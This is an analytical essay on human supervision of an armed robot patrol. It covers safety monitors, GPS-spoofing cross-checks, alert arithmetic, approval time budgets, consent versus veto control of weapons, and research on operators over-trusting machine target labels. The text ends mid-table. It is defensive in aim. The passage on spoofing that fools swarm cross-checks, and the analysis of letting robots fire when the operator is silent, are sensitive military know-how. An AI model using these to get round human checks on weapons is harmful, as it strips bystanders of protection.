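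In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a separate safety program on a small wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. The program stopped the robot whenever its laser scanner detected something within five centimetres. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They also proved mathematically that the program would eventually stop the robot in response to an obstacle, but not how soon. The safety program used the same scanner as the navigation software, so a fault in the scanner could make both fail.

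*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) describes the test closest to the patrol's watch. A real robot patrolled a small labyrinth divided into ten parts. Each part had a score that rose while the robot was elsewhere and fell while the robot was observing it. Before the patrol, a computer worked out which combinations of position and score were safe, given how fast the robot could move. During the patrol, the monitor only had to check whether the current combination was one of them, which took 0.3 milliseconds. When the robot loitered and neglected two parts, the monitor raised an alert before either score reached its limit, whereas a simple alarm would have sounded only at the limit.

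The same idea would help with the order to watch the crossroads, which allows gaps of up to 30 seconds. If the nearest drone needs 12 seconds to get back into position, the sergeant should get an alert 18 seconds into a gap. Nenchev and Sotiriadis had no false alerts, but they ran only three trials in each configuration, all in one labyrinth.

Other monitors learn from examples what failure looks like, which helps when nobody can write down the condition to check for. In 40 trials of a real robot doing a packing job, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. There were no false triggers, but with only 40 trials, that result is compatible with a false trigger in about one trial in 14. *ReAP* (2026) tested a monitor on robots that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on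 failures and its accuracy on successes, was 0.80. The test recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robots, so it measured detection but not recovery.

These results are encouraging, but they come from single robots in orderly places. A learned monitor also needs examples of failure, and an army would have trouble collecting enough realistic examples of the failures an enemy causes before fighting that enemy.

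### A robot's report and independent evidence

A monitor can only test the conditions that people have given it, using the data it receives. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a robot that may set off no alarm when it grasps the wrong cup, because nothing has malfunctioned. Similarly, D1 can pass every technical check while sending a clear, live picture of the wrong crossroads. A robot parked in a farmyard also complies with the order if nobody wrote down that the robots should stay out.

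Wrong data are harder to deal with, because the condition itself may be correct. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) contains a rule that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary using the position, speed and even the position's accuracy reported by the aircraft's own GPS. G2's position reports also come from its own receiver.

Suppose G2 is 2 metres from the bank of the stream, but a 30-metre position error makes it report 32 metres. The monitor then records the condition as met, with 17 metres to spare.

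D1 is overhead and has G2 in its picture. From D1's position, the direction of its camera and the distance to the ground, the station can calculate that G2 is 2 metres from the bank. Each robot's position may be off by 5 metres, and measuring from the picture may add another 5, so ordinary error could explain a difference of up to 15 metres between this result and the position G2 reports. A difference of 30 metres means that something is wrong. It doesn't show which robot has the bad position, so G2 should halt while the sergeant looks at D1's picture. If the picture shows water right beside G2, then G2's reported position is the wrong one.

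The cross-check fails if both robots have the same error. An enemy transmitter that fools both satellite receivers could shift both positions by 30 metres in the same direction. The station would then put D1 in the wrong place, and G2 in the wrong place relative to it, and the two positions would agree perfectly. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot in defences that compare the drones' positions with each other. The way round it is to include something whose position doesn't depend on satellites, such as the footbridge over the stream:

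| | G2's report | G2's position from D1's picture | The footbridge's position from D1's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only G2's position is wrong | 32 metres from the bank | 2 metres from the bank | Matches the map |
| Both positions are wrong by the same 30 metres | 32 metres from the bank | 32 metres from the bank | 30 metres away from where it is on the map |

When some of the drones had fixed references, the defence in that paper reduced the position error of the others from about 10 metres to 0.39 metres. In a simulation with computer-generated camera images, it reduced a drift of 3.2 metres to a median error of 7 centimetres.

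When no second robot is nearby, the station can compare the movement it commanded with the movement it observed, as Nenchev and Sotiriadis recommend. If G2's wheels have turned far enough for 60 metres but its reported position has moved only 30 metres, one of the two measurements is wrong. This comparison catches errors that build up during the drive but can miss an error that was there from the start, because the reported movement still looks right.

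The satellite signal also provides clues, such as its strength and whether the measurements fit together. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested these clues on real data from false-signal attacks on a drone and on ground vehicles. They were useful, but stealthier attacks produced data that looked more like normal operation.

Soldiers can also use independent evidence to check other parts of the order. A truck that drives through D1's picture should also appear in G1's, and if it doesn't, one of the feeds may be frozen. If G3's log records no shots, another robot's camera or microphone can confirm that G3 didn't fire.

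Each cross-check occupies a camera, though, and D1 may not be able to watch G2 and the crossroads at the same time. It makes sense to cross-check when a wrong position would do the most damage. The patrol could check each ground robot once before it comes within 50 metres of the stream, and again after any suspected jamming.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose the station makes 1,000 checks, and in 5 of them a robot has departed from the order. The monitor detects 95% of these departures and wrongly flags 2% of the other checks.

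Real alerts = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alerts = 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

Share of alerts that are real = 4.75 / (4.75 + 19.9) = 19%

The sergeant gets about 25 alerts, and four out of five are false, even though the monitor is right in 98% of checks. Robots depart from the order so rarely that wrongly flagging just 2% of the checks in which they follow it produces far more false alerts than real ones.

With four ground robots reporting every five seconds, the stream condition alone produces 1,000 checks in about 21 minutes. If the sergeant spends 20 seconds on each alert, 25 alerts take about eight minutes, or 40% of that time. In the queueing model for eight robots, the robots' own requests already take 58%.

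The station can raise or lower the amount of evidence it requires before it raises an alert. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Real departures caught | Other checks wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share that are real | Real departures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter: slight signs are enough | 99% | 5% | 55 | 9% | 0.05 |
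| Middle | 95% | 2% | 25 | 19% | 0.25 |
| Looser: only strong signs count | 80% | 0.5% | 9 | 45% | 1 |

The best setting depends on how bad it is to miss a departure. Going from the looser setting to the middle one adds about 15 false alerts and catches another 0.75 departures, so it is worthwhile if one missed departure is at least as bad as 20 false alerts. Going from the middle setting to the stricter one adds 30 false alerts and catches another 0.2 departures, so it is worthwhile only if one missed departure is at least as bad as about 150 false alerts. Missing a robot that crosses the stream might be that bad, but missing one that reaches its post slightly late is not. Each condition should therefore have its own threshold.

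Noisy position data can make a robot appear to cross a limit repeatedly, setting off a string of alerts. Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest waiting for several failures in a row before alerting. If the patrol's station required two, and the checks were independent, the monitor would catch 90% of departures (0.95²) and wrongly flag only 0.04% of other cases (0.02²). About 92% of alerts would then be real.

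That figure is too optimistic for the field, because a satellite error often lasts for minutes, so a false failure tends to repeat at the next check. G2 may also move five metres closer to the water in the five seconds before the second check. Looking through another robot's camera is a better second test, because the camera is unlikely to share the receiver's error.

The same arithmetic applies to learned monitors. A monitor that was right 80% of the time about both good and bad behaviour would raise 203 alerts in 1,000 checks, and only four of them would be real.

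False alerts are also hard to count. If the sergeant halts G2 after an alert, nobody can be certain whether it would have crossed the stream. *Physical AI* points out that preventing a failure doesn't make the alarm false. After a mission, a unit could run the halted robot's plan in simulation to see where it would have gone.

### Video feeds, maps and summaries

Eight separate video feeds give the most detail but are the hardest to follow. The sergeant can watch each robot for only three seconds a minute, so each feed goes unwatched 95% of the time. The sergeant also has to recognize that a truck on the left of one feed is the same truck on the right of another. Xu and colleagues argue that scattered feeds and panels make people combine and rotate the views in their heads, but they didn't test their own display against such a layout.

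A shared map shows the robots, the stream and the 15-metre line together, so soldiers can see at a glance which robot is closest to a limit. But the map is only as current as the reports it is based on. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots on a map to search for targets. They found an average of 19.9 targets with no communication delay and 16.7 with a ten-second delay in each direction. When the delayed map also showed a faint shadow of where each robot should be by the time a command took effect, they found 18.9, which wasn't significantly different from the result with no delay.

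The shadow is worth copying, but it must look different from a real report. The software drew the shadow by assuming that each robot kept its speed and heading, so if G2 had stopped or turned towards the water, its shadow would still have moved along the expected path.

The Army Research Laboratory was already testing summaries of a whole group in the 2000s. Haas, Fields and colleagues (2009), in *Extreme Scalability*, designed a display for 40 simulated drones that escorted a convoy of four trucks and searched for roadside bombs. Next to an overhead view, green, yellow and red lights summarised the swarm's speed, strength, capability and spread, and text boxes reported on its activities and on the convoy. Sixteen Marines had to respond to changes while doing a second task on another screen. Some versions of the display added spoken messages, vibrations from a belt, or both:

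| Display | Average response time | Workload (TLX) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.84 seconds | 27 |
| With vibration | 1.71 seconds | 11 |
| With speech | 1.55 seconds | 10 |
| With both | 1.38 seconds | 11 |

All three additions were significantly better than the visual display alone, but not significantly different from each other. They probably helped because the Marines didn't have to keep looking back at the swarm, a problem a sergeant would also face. The Marines recognised 99.9% of the signals, so the display was clear. However, they only had to name each signal. They couldn't control the swarm, and they never had to find out which of the 40 drones had caused a yellow light.

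A more recent experiment also suggests that summaries make the work easier without necessarily improving the result. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, had people search a mock disaster site with one real robot. Each person did two runs, and in one of them the screen also showed scores for radiation, signs of people and interference with the robot's laser. With the scores, the 14 people included in the analysis had a lower workload and switched control modes faster when the situation changed, but they didn't find significantly more victims. The researchers tested twelve measures without correcting for the number of tests, so the faster switching (p = 0.04) could be a chance finding.

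Xu and colleagues' mixed-reality table, the miniature model that pilots viewed through a headset, combines several of these approaches. It comes with a flat map, a status board and one camera view at a time. The pilots mostly watched the model, used the board for alerts and turned to the camera when flying by hand. The scores below run from 0 to 1, except for workload, which runs from 1 to 10:

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
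|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which buildings drones were working on | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Knowing how many buildings had finished surfaces | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The pilots became less aware of drone status as the fleet grew. They got better at saying where the drones were working but worse at saying what the drones had finished, which a sergeant checking an order needs to know at least as much. The experiment did not compare the table with another display, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to the table and how much to the number of drones.

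An early version automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler zoom. This design lesson is useful even without a headset.

For the patrol, the most sensible choice is probably a shared map in the centre, a short ranked list of alerts, one video feed on demand, and a spoken message for the few alerts that can't wait. This judgment draws on separate experiments, none of which compared all four kinds of display.

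### When a robot loses its link

After G4's link fails, its icon stays on the map at the last position it reported, but the area where G4 could be keeps growing. After two minutes, that area is a circle with a radius of 120 metres, nine times the area it covered after 40 seconds. The map should show that circle with the age of the last report next to it.

The circle can stop growing if the sergeant knows what G4 does when it is cut off. Suppose G4 is instructed to stop after 30 seconds without contact. Then it can't be more than about 30 metres from its last reported position, however long the silence lasts. This works only if G4 can detect that the link is down. A jammer near the control station might block G4's reports while the station's signals still reach G4, so G4 would keep driving. To prevent this, the station should acknowledge each report, and G4 should start counting when the acknowledgements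 stop.

The simulated drones in Xu and colleagues' experiment could hold their position or return home when a serious problem arose, such as losing GPS. On the patrol, a robot that stops may be in the open, and a drone that hovers will eventually run out of battery. A ground robot that heads straight home may cross the stream. The instruction for a lost link therefore has to meet the same conditions as the rest of the order, and the sergeant should rehearse it with the main plan. For G2, going back along its own tracks is safer than taking the shortest way. The guns on G3 and G4 should stay locked while the link is down.

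When G4 reconnects, its icon may turn green because it is in the right place. The icon doesn't show whether G4 met the condition about the stream, which covers the whole journey. The station should retrieve G4's stored positions and use them to check the minutes it was out of contact. If the data have a gap, the condition stays unknown. Even a complete record comes only from G4, so a sergeant who suspects jamming may want a drone to look for wheel tracks on the bank.

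### When to leave a swarm alone

Some groups of robots need time to settle after a command, and a supervisor who steps in too early can make things worse. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. In a simulation by Walker and colleagues, each robot slightly misread the new direction a person ordered. The robots then averaged their directions with their neighbours' every two seconds until all the connected robots were going the same way.

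Suppose the order is to go north, and four robots head 40 degrees left, 10 degrees left, 20 degrees right and 30 degrees right of north. Their average heading is north, so if all four can sense each other, one round of averaging turns them all north. If the supervisor sees them spreading out and immediately repeats the order, each robot could misread it again.

In the experiment, people with no delay gave about 28 direction commands each, compared with about 18 when there was a delay. Their swarms held together less well, with a connection score of 0.084 instead of 0.111, but they found more targets. Waiting helped the swarm stay together, but it didn't make up for working with old information.

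In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of mathematical models of swarms, and showed how to calculate the best moment for a command. They thought people had a limited ability to judge that moment and that software could help. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people could learn to get close to the best timing, and that a display showing how far the swarm had settled could improve their performance.

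Limiting the supervisor's influence automatically has proved harder. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, wrote software to protect a swarm from harmful commands while letting useful ones through. It seemed to work with simulated commands but failed with real people.

Inexperienced supervisors may be especially likely to step in early. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and help it once in each of four scenarios. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to solve its own problem. The study used only one robot, and only five participants counted as experienced, so it provides little evidence about swarms. Still, it suggests that new supervisors need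 to see what a normal recovery looks like.

The patrol's ground robots each follow their own route, so settling matters less for them than for drones flying in formation. If the four drones normally take 20 seconds to spread out after a command, the station can show a 20-second countdown and hold back spacing alerts until it ends. It should never hold back an alert about a fixed limit, because a drone 10 seconds from a forbidden area needs a halt command at once, even if that disturbs the other three.

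## Approving or stopping an attack within seconds

If the sergeant halts a drone by mistake, it can start moving again a few seconds later, but nobody can undo a shot. When G3 requests permission at 05:57 to fire at the truck, the sergeant has to know what the truck is, whether the order and the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, who is near it, and whether the picture is current.

### What the patrol can prepare

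Nobody could settle all of this from scratch in under a minute, but the patrol can do much of the work before it leaves:

| Question | Prepare beforehand | Check when the request arrives |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Pictures of the enemy, friendly and civilian trucks in the area; friendly positions on the map | Whether this truck matches, if possible from a second robot's angle |
| Do the order and the rules allow an attack? | The area, period and kinds of target for which G3 may request a shot | Whether anything has changed, such as people getting out to surrender |
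| Who is nearby? | A map of houses and schools, and the distance at which G3's gun endangers bystanders | Who is in the wider view now |
| Is the picture current? | A maximum age, such as three seconds, above which the approval button stays locked | Whether anything in the picture is moving |

The station can automatically check the area, the period and the age of the picture, and reject the request if any check fails. The sergeant can then spend the time on the truck and the people around it. A gunsight shows little of the surroundings, so the station should display D1's wider view beside the gunsight view.

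Armies already have ways to give permission to fire in advance. An opinion article, The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), describes three levels of permission that US commanders set for their units. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows fire only against targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows it against anything not positively identified as friendly. The patrol's order is close to weapons hold.

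A lawful attack can still be a mistake. It might, for example, make local people stop giving the force information. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The sergeant has neither adviser in the vehicle, so the commander has to settle the policy question beforehand, perhaps by forbidding any shot at the crossroads on market day.

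Even with live video, soldiers can approve the wrong target if their map is out of date. In February 2026 a US strike hit a girls' school in southern Iran. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that it killed at least 157 people, most of them students, and that the likely cause was outdated intelligence rather than AI itself. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, people had validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. One more person checking the same records would probably have approved it too. The patrol's map of houses and schools therefore needs a date, and someone should compare it with what the drones see as they approach. Bloomberg reports that some targeting experts hope software will make such comparisons automatically, for example by checking a target against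 Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person.

### A time budget for three requests

Suppose three trucks drive up to the crossroads later in the watch, when G4 is back in contact. G3 requests permission to fire at two of them, and at the same moment G4 requests permission to fire at the third. Messages take 2 seconds each way, the sergeant needs 15 seconds to inspect each truck, and the trucks stay in view for 40 seconds.

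| Request | Inspection starts | Inspection ends | Answer reaches the robot | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Second | 17 seconds | 32 seconds | 34 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Third | 32 seconds | 47 seconds | 49 seconds | 9 seconds too late |

A faster radio would hardly help. If the link took 1 second each way, the third answer would still arrive too late, at 47 seconds. Cutting each inspection from 15 seconds to 12 would instead get it there just in time, at 40 seconds, but the soldier would probably spend three seconds less searching for bystanders.

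Even a single request can fail if the sergeant is busy. If the request waits more than 21 seconds, the answer will come too late, and the average wait calculated earlier for eight robots was 17 seconds.

The scene also changes while the sergeant is deciding. If the request comes with a still picture, that picture is 19 seconds old when the first approval reaches G3, and someone walking at 1.5 metres a second could have covered almost 30 metres. With live video, the approval arrives 4 seconds after the last frame the sergeant sees, which is enough time to walk 6 metres. So the sergeant should decide from live video, and each approval should expire after a few seconds. G3 needs no permission to hold its fire, so it should also do that if someone walks into its sights after the approval.

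### Four ways to deal with the third request

| Remedy | When the answers arrive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let the third request lapse | 19 and 34 seconds | A military truck gets away |
| Approve the trucks as a group | 29 seconds, if one inspection of the group takes 25 | One mistake covers all three trucks |
| Pass the third to a second soldier | 19, 34 and 19 seconds | Both soldiers answer it, or neither does |
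| Let the robot proceed | It needs no answer | Nobody catches a wrong identification |

Letting the request lapse is the best default for this patrol, because a drone can often keep following the truck, so G4 may get another chance. But the order in which requests arrive is a bad way to choose which truck escapes. The station could put the most dangerous truck first, using priorities the commander set beforehand.

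Group approval is quick when the trucks are close together and one wide view shows all of them. But if the last truck belongs to a farmer who got stuck behind the other two, the sergeant would also be approving an attack on a civilian. The sergeant should be able to remove one truck from the group without starting again, and the approval should end if the trucks separate.

In theory, passing the request to the second soldier gives the best result. The 21 seconds to spare are enough to notice the request and find the truck on the map, provided the soldier isn't already busy. Each armed robot should have one named soldier in charge of it, so the station has to show that G4's request has moved and remove the sergeant's button for approving it.

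Letting the robot proceed makes sense in some kinds of combat. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider. Many warships carry Phalanx guns, and when too many missiles approach for people to handle, an operator can switch the guns to automatic. If requests for approval lapsed in that situation, missiles would hit the ship, and few civilian objects fly at a ship the way a missile does. At a crossroads, civilian trucks are common, and the patrol can usually survive letting a military one go. A commander could therefore reasonably let G3 fire by itself on an incoming drone but never on a vehicle.

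Sending the sergeant fewer requests would be better still. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports how often people in an experiment correctly detected targets, and how often they raised false alarms, when they had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify. The purpose was to let software decide which cases to classify itself and which to send to a person. For an armed patrol, it would be safest to let the software only reject targets, such as those outside the permitted area, and have the sergeant inspect everything that might lead to a shot.

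### What silence should mean

Engineers use "management by consent" for systems in which a person must approve each attack, and "management by exception" for systems in which a person has the right to stop attacks. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation that distinguishes the two. At step 5, the machine acts only if a person approves. At step 6, it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At step 7, it acts and then informs the person.

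Some attacks can't be stopped once they start, so the sergeant must have time to object beforehand. A machine-gun bullet covers 300 metres in less than half a second, so a veto over G3 works only if G3 announces the shot and waits. A drone that dives at its target for 20 seconds can still be stopped during the dive. If the picture takes 2 seconds to arrive and the stop order takes another 2, the sergeant can inspect the picture for 15 seconds and have one second to spare.

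Suppose G3 and G4 wait 40 seconds and then fire unless the sergeant objects. The sergeant still gives the third answer at 49 seconds, so an objection to that shot would come nine seconds after the robot fired.

Over many requests, the default changes which errors occur. Take 90 requests in which the machine has identified 81 targets correctly and 9 wrongly. The sergeant answers 60 of them in time and gets them all right. The other 30 contain the same proportion of mistakes, so 27 of those targets are right and 3 are wrong:

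| If the sergeant is silent | Right targets attacked | Right targets missed | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot holds its fire | 54 | 27 | 0 |
| The robot fires | 81 | 0 | 3 |

Letting the machine fire when the operator doesn't respond is worthwhile in this case only if one wrong attack is less bad than nine missed targets. If the machine were right 99% of the time, it would be worthwhile only if one wrong attack were less bad than 99 missed targets. Better recognition strengthens the case for letting the machine fire, but how much a missed target matters depends on where the machine is used. A missile that isn't stopped can sink a ship, while a truck that gets away may be found again further down the road.

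An enemy can also cause silence by jamming the link. This keeps the patrol from firing if silence means "hold fire". If silence means "fire", jamming removes the only human check on the guns, and the sergeant may not know that an attack is about to happen.

Armies are interested in vetoes largely because they let one person supervise more machines. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites earlier studies in which one operator could control four or five vehicles when the automation needed consent to act. The number rose sharply only under management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it. Cowen and Williams (2021), however, recommend consent in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* because it keeps the operator actively engaged. They make an exception for situations with almost no time to respond, such as defence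 against hypersonic weapons. Their paper is a design essay and reports no experiment of its own.

Rebensky and colleagues compared consent with veto in an experiment where 41 people each flew four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers and labelled them as friendly, enemy or neutral, and about 92% of the labels were correct. In the consent version, a label counted only after the person had confirmed it. In the veto version, the drone confirmed its own label, and the person could look it up and change it. The veto version was step 7 on the scale, so the experiment didn't test a timed veto.

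People ended up with 89.1% of targets right under consent and 88.5% under veto, which wasn't a significant difference, and workload was about the same. But under veto they corrected fewer of the drones' mislabels and found fewer of the targets the drones missed. Overall accuracy can hide this because most labels were right and needed no correction. The few wrong labels matter most for a soldier with machine guns. However, each mission had only two mislabels, and participants could change a label later, so the result is a reason to be wary of vetoes, but it doesn't measure how many wrong shots they would cause.

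### How well people check a machine's targets

The worked example assumed that the sergeant was right whenever there was time to answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

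When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of all trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. They had unlimited time to decide, so time alone doesn't keep a robot from swaying a decision. Those who changed their minds had been less confident in their first answers. The researchers deliberately made the task ambiguous and say that it doesn't model real targeting. A sergeant looking at a live picture of a truck has much more information than someone trying to remember a symbol.

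Soldiers in training did better on a task where they could check the answer for themselves. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with advice from an AI, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for university-educated members of the public of about the same age. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

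Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, but this may overstate their distrust. The paper counts advice as followed only when a cadet switches to it, and the figure covers 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start. The cadets' lower rate of giving in to wrong advice is more convincing, although the experiment can't show whether their training caused it.

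*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* looked at the effect of time more directly. People had to decide whether two faces matched, with help from a recognition system. Under the greatest time pressure, they did worse on their own, followed the system more, and gained most from its help. They didn't accept significantly more of its errors, but the system made too few errors for a firm conclusion. At every level of time pressure, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone.

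The face-matching result counts against the assumption that human review must improve a machine's decisions. It doesn't settle whether review improves decisions about weapons, because matching two faces is a narrow task. For example, a machine can be better than a person at recognising a truck and still have no information about the wedding party behind it.

A machine that raises many false alarms can even make people worse at the task. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searching for simulated underwater mines were less able to tell mines from other objects with such a machine than without one. Showing people the machine's reasons seems to help. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which people who saw these reasons accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect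 ones. G3's request could therefore name the features that made it label the truck as military, as long as the sergeant can take them in within the 15 seconds.

### The dispute over human judgment

The Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, adding a chapter on the future. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, the chapter says that humans now initiate actions, but it also describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

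The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Hegseth similarly told a Senate committee in the spring that "humans make decisions", according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). These statements describe the present, so they don't contradict the new chapter, which describes a possible future. But they don't commit the Pentagon to having a person approve each attack in the future. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI in the process.

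Supporters of more autonomy argue that people should look for human judgment in the decisions made before an attack. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, points out that people design a weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He proposes training and certifying the people who plan such missions, making units work through a checklist of restrictions, and investigating mistakes. If a certified staff has planned a lawful attack, he thinks the commander has exercised enough judgment to launch the weapon. He adds that armies have worked this way for generations with mines, which kill without anyone's approval at the time.

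Supporters of autonomous weapons also object to comparing machines with perfect soldiers. Heller (2023) argues that critics imagine a human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real crews under stress can do worse than their machines. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian before the crew overruled it. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects autonomous weapons with suitable control measures to make the use of force more ethical.

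Some armies also want more autonomy because they are losing so many drone operators. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Ukraine wants to get its operators off the battlefield and, ultimately, to make its drones fully autonomous.

Critics mainly reply that a person with only seconds for each decision approves attacks without exercising judgment. Marijan argues that when machines recommend targets faster than people can question them, human judgment becomes a procedure. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point about Ukraine, where more targets can appear than any operator could review. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

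Critics often cite 2024 reports that officers approved targets from Israel's Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats this as documented, but Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the early accounts of such quick decisions were probably wrong. The case is weaker evidence than critics tend to suggest, though their argument doesn't depend on it.

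Others challenge the comparison with human soldiers. Bo (2025) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that accuracy isn't the only issue, because the machine takes over a role people had understood to depend on human judgment.

*We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay Ramos published in October (Ramos, 2026), bases its argument on a mistake he made. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He approved the shot, but his men fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

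Ramos accepts that software might have spotted a contradiction between his sources, but he wants it only to inform the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doesn't think more data or computing power will enable a machine to judge which. He also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His story shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong, though not that people judge well in combat. The sergeant therefore has good reason to ask whether D2 and G3 identified the truck independently.

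Ramos and the supporters of autonomy disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The Blaze's article supports letting them fire in the Taiwan Strait, but would require a person to authorise each attack in a crowded city. They still disagree about how much that authorisation is worth when requests come quickly.

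Fifteen seconds is too short to assess an attack from scratch, as the critics say, but Deveraux is right that the commander and the sergeant can do most of the assessment beforehand. Nobody can know in advance who will be standing beside the truck at 05:57, though, and for a patrol at a crossroads that is reason enough to keep approval before each shot. That approval only needs to catch what has changed since the commander gave the order.

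Even serving that purpose takes time, but neither the American directive nor the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" (quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site) sets a minimum number of seconds. Summers wants governments to redesign oversight for faster targeting instead of abandoning it, and to agree now on which judgments humans should still make.

A commander can start more simply, by limiting requests. On the time budget above, the sergeant can properly inspect two trucks in 40 seconds, so any further request should go to a second soldier or lapse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that the time to intervene is shortest when operations are fastest, and that a system whose recommendations people almost always approve is in effect making the decision. The paper advises measuring how often people reject recommendations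 and recording why. If the sergeant has approved 200 requests in a row, the machine may be excellent or the sergeant may have stopped inspecting them carefully, and the commander needs to find out which before the next patrol.

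## Why supervisors accept wrong information from machines

A long run of correct recommendations gives supervisors good reason to trust a machine, but it also makes them less likely to catch its next mistake. In the best-documented military case, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

Patriot crews had much the same task as the sergeant when G3 reports a military truck. A computer labelled an object, and people who couldn't see it had to decide quickly whether to believe the label. But Patriot's radar, control van and several missile launchers work as one weapon, so the crews' experience can't show what happens when a person divides attention among eight robots.

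In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

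| What the crew had | What was wrong | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
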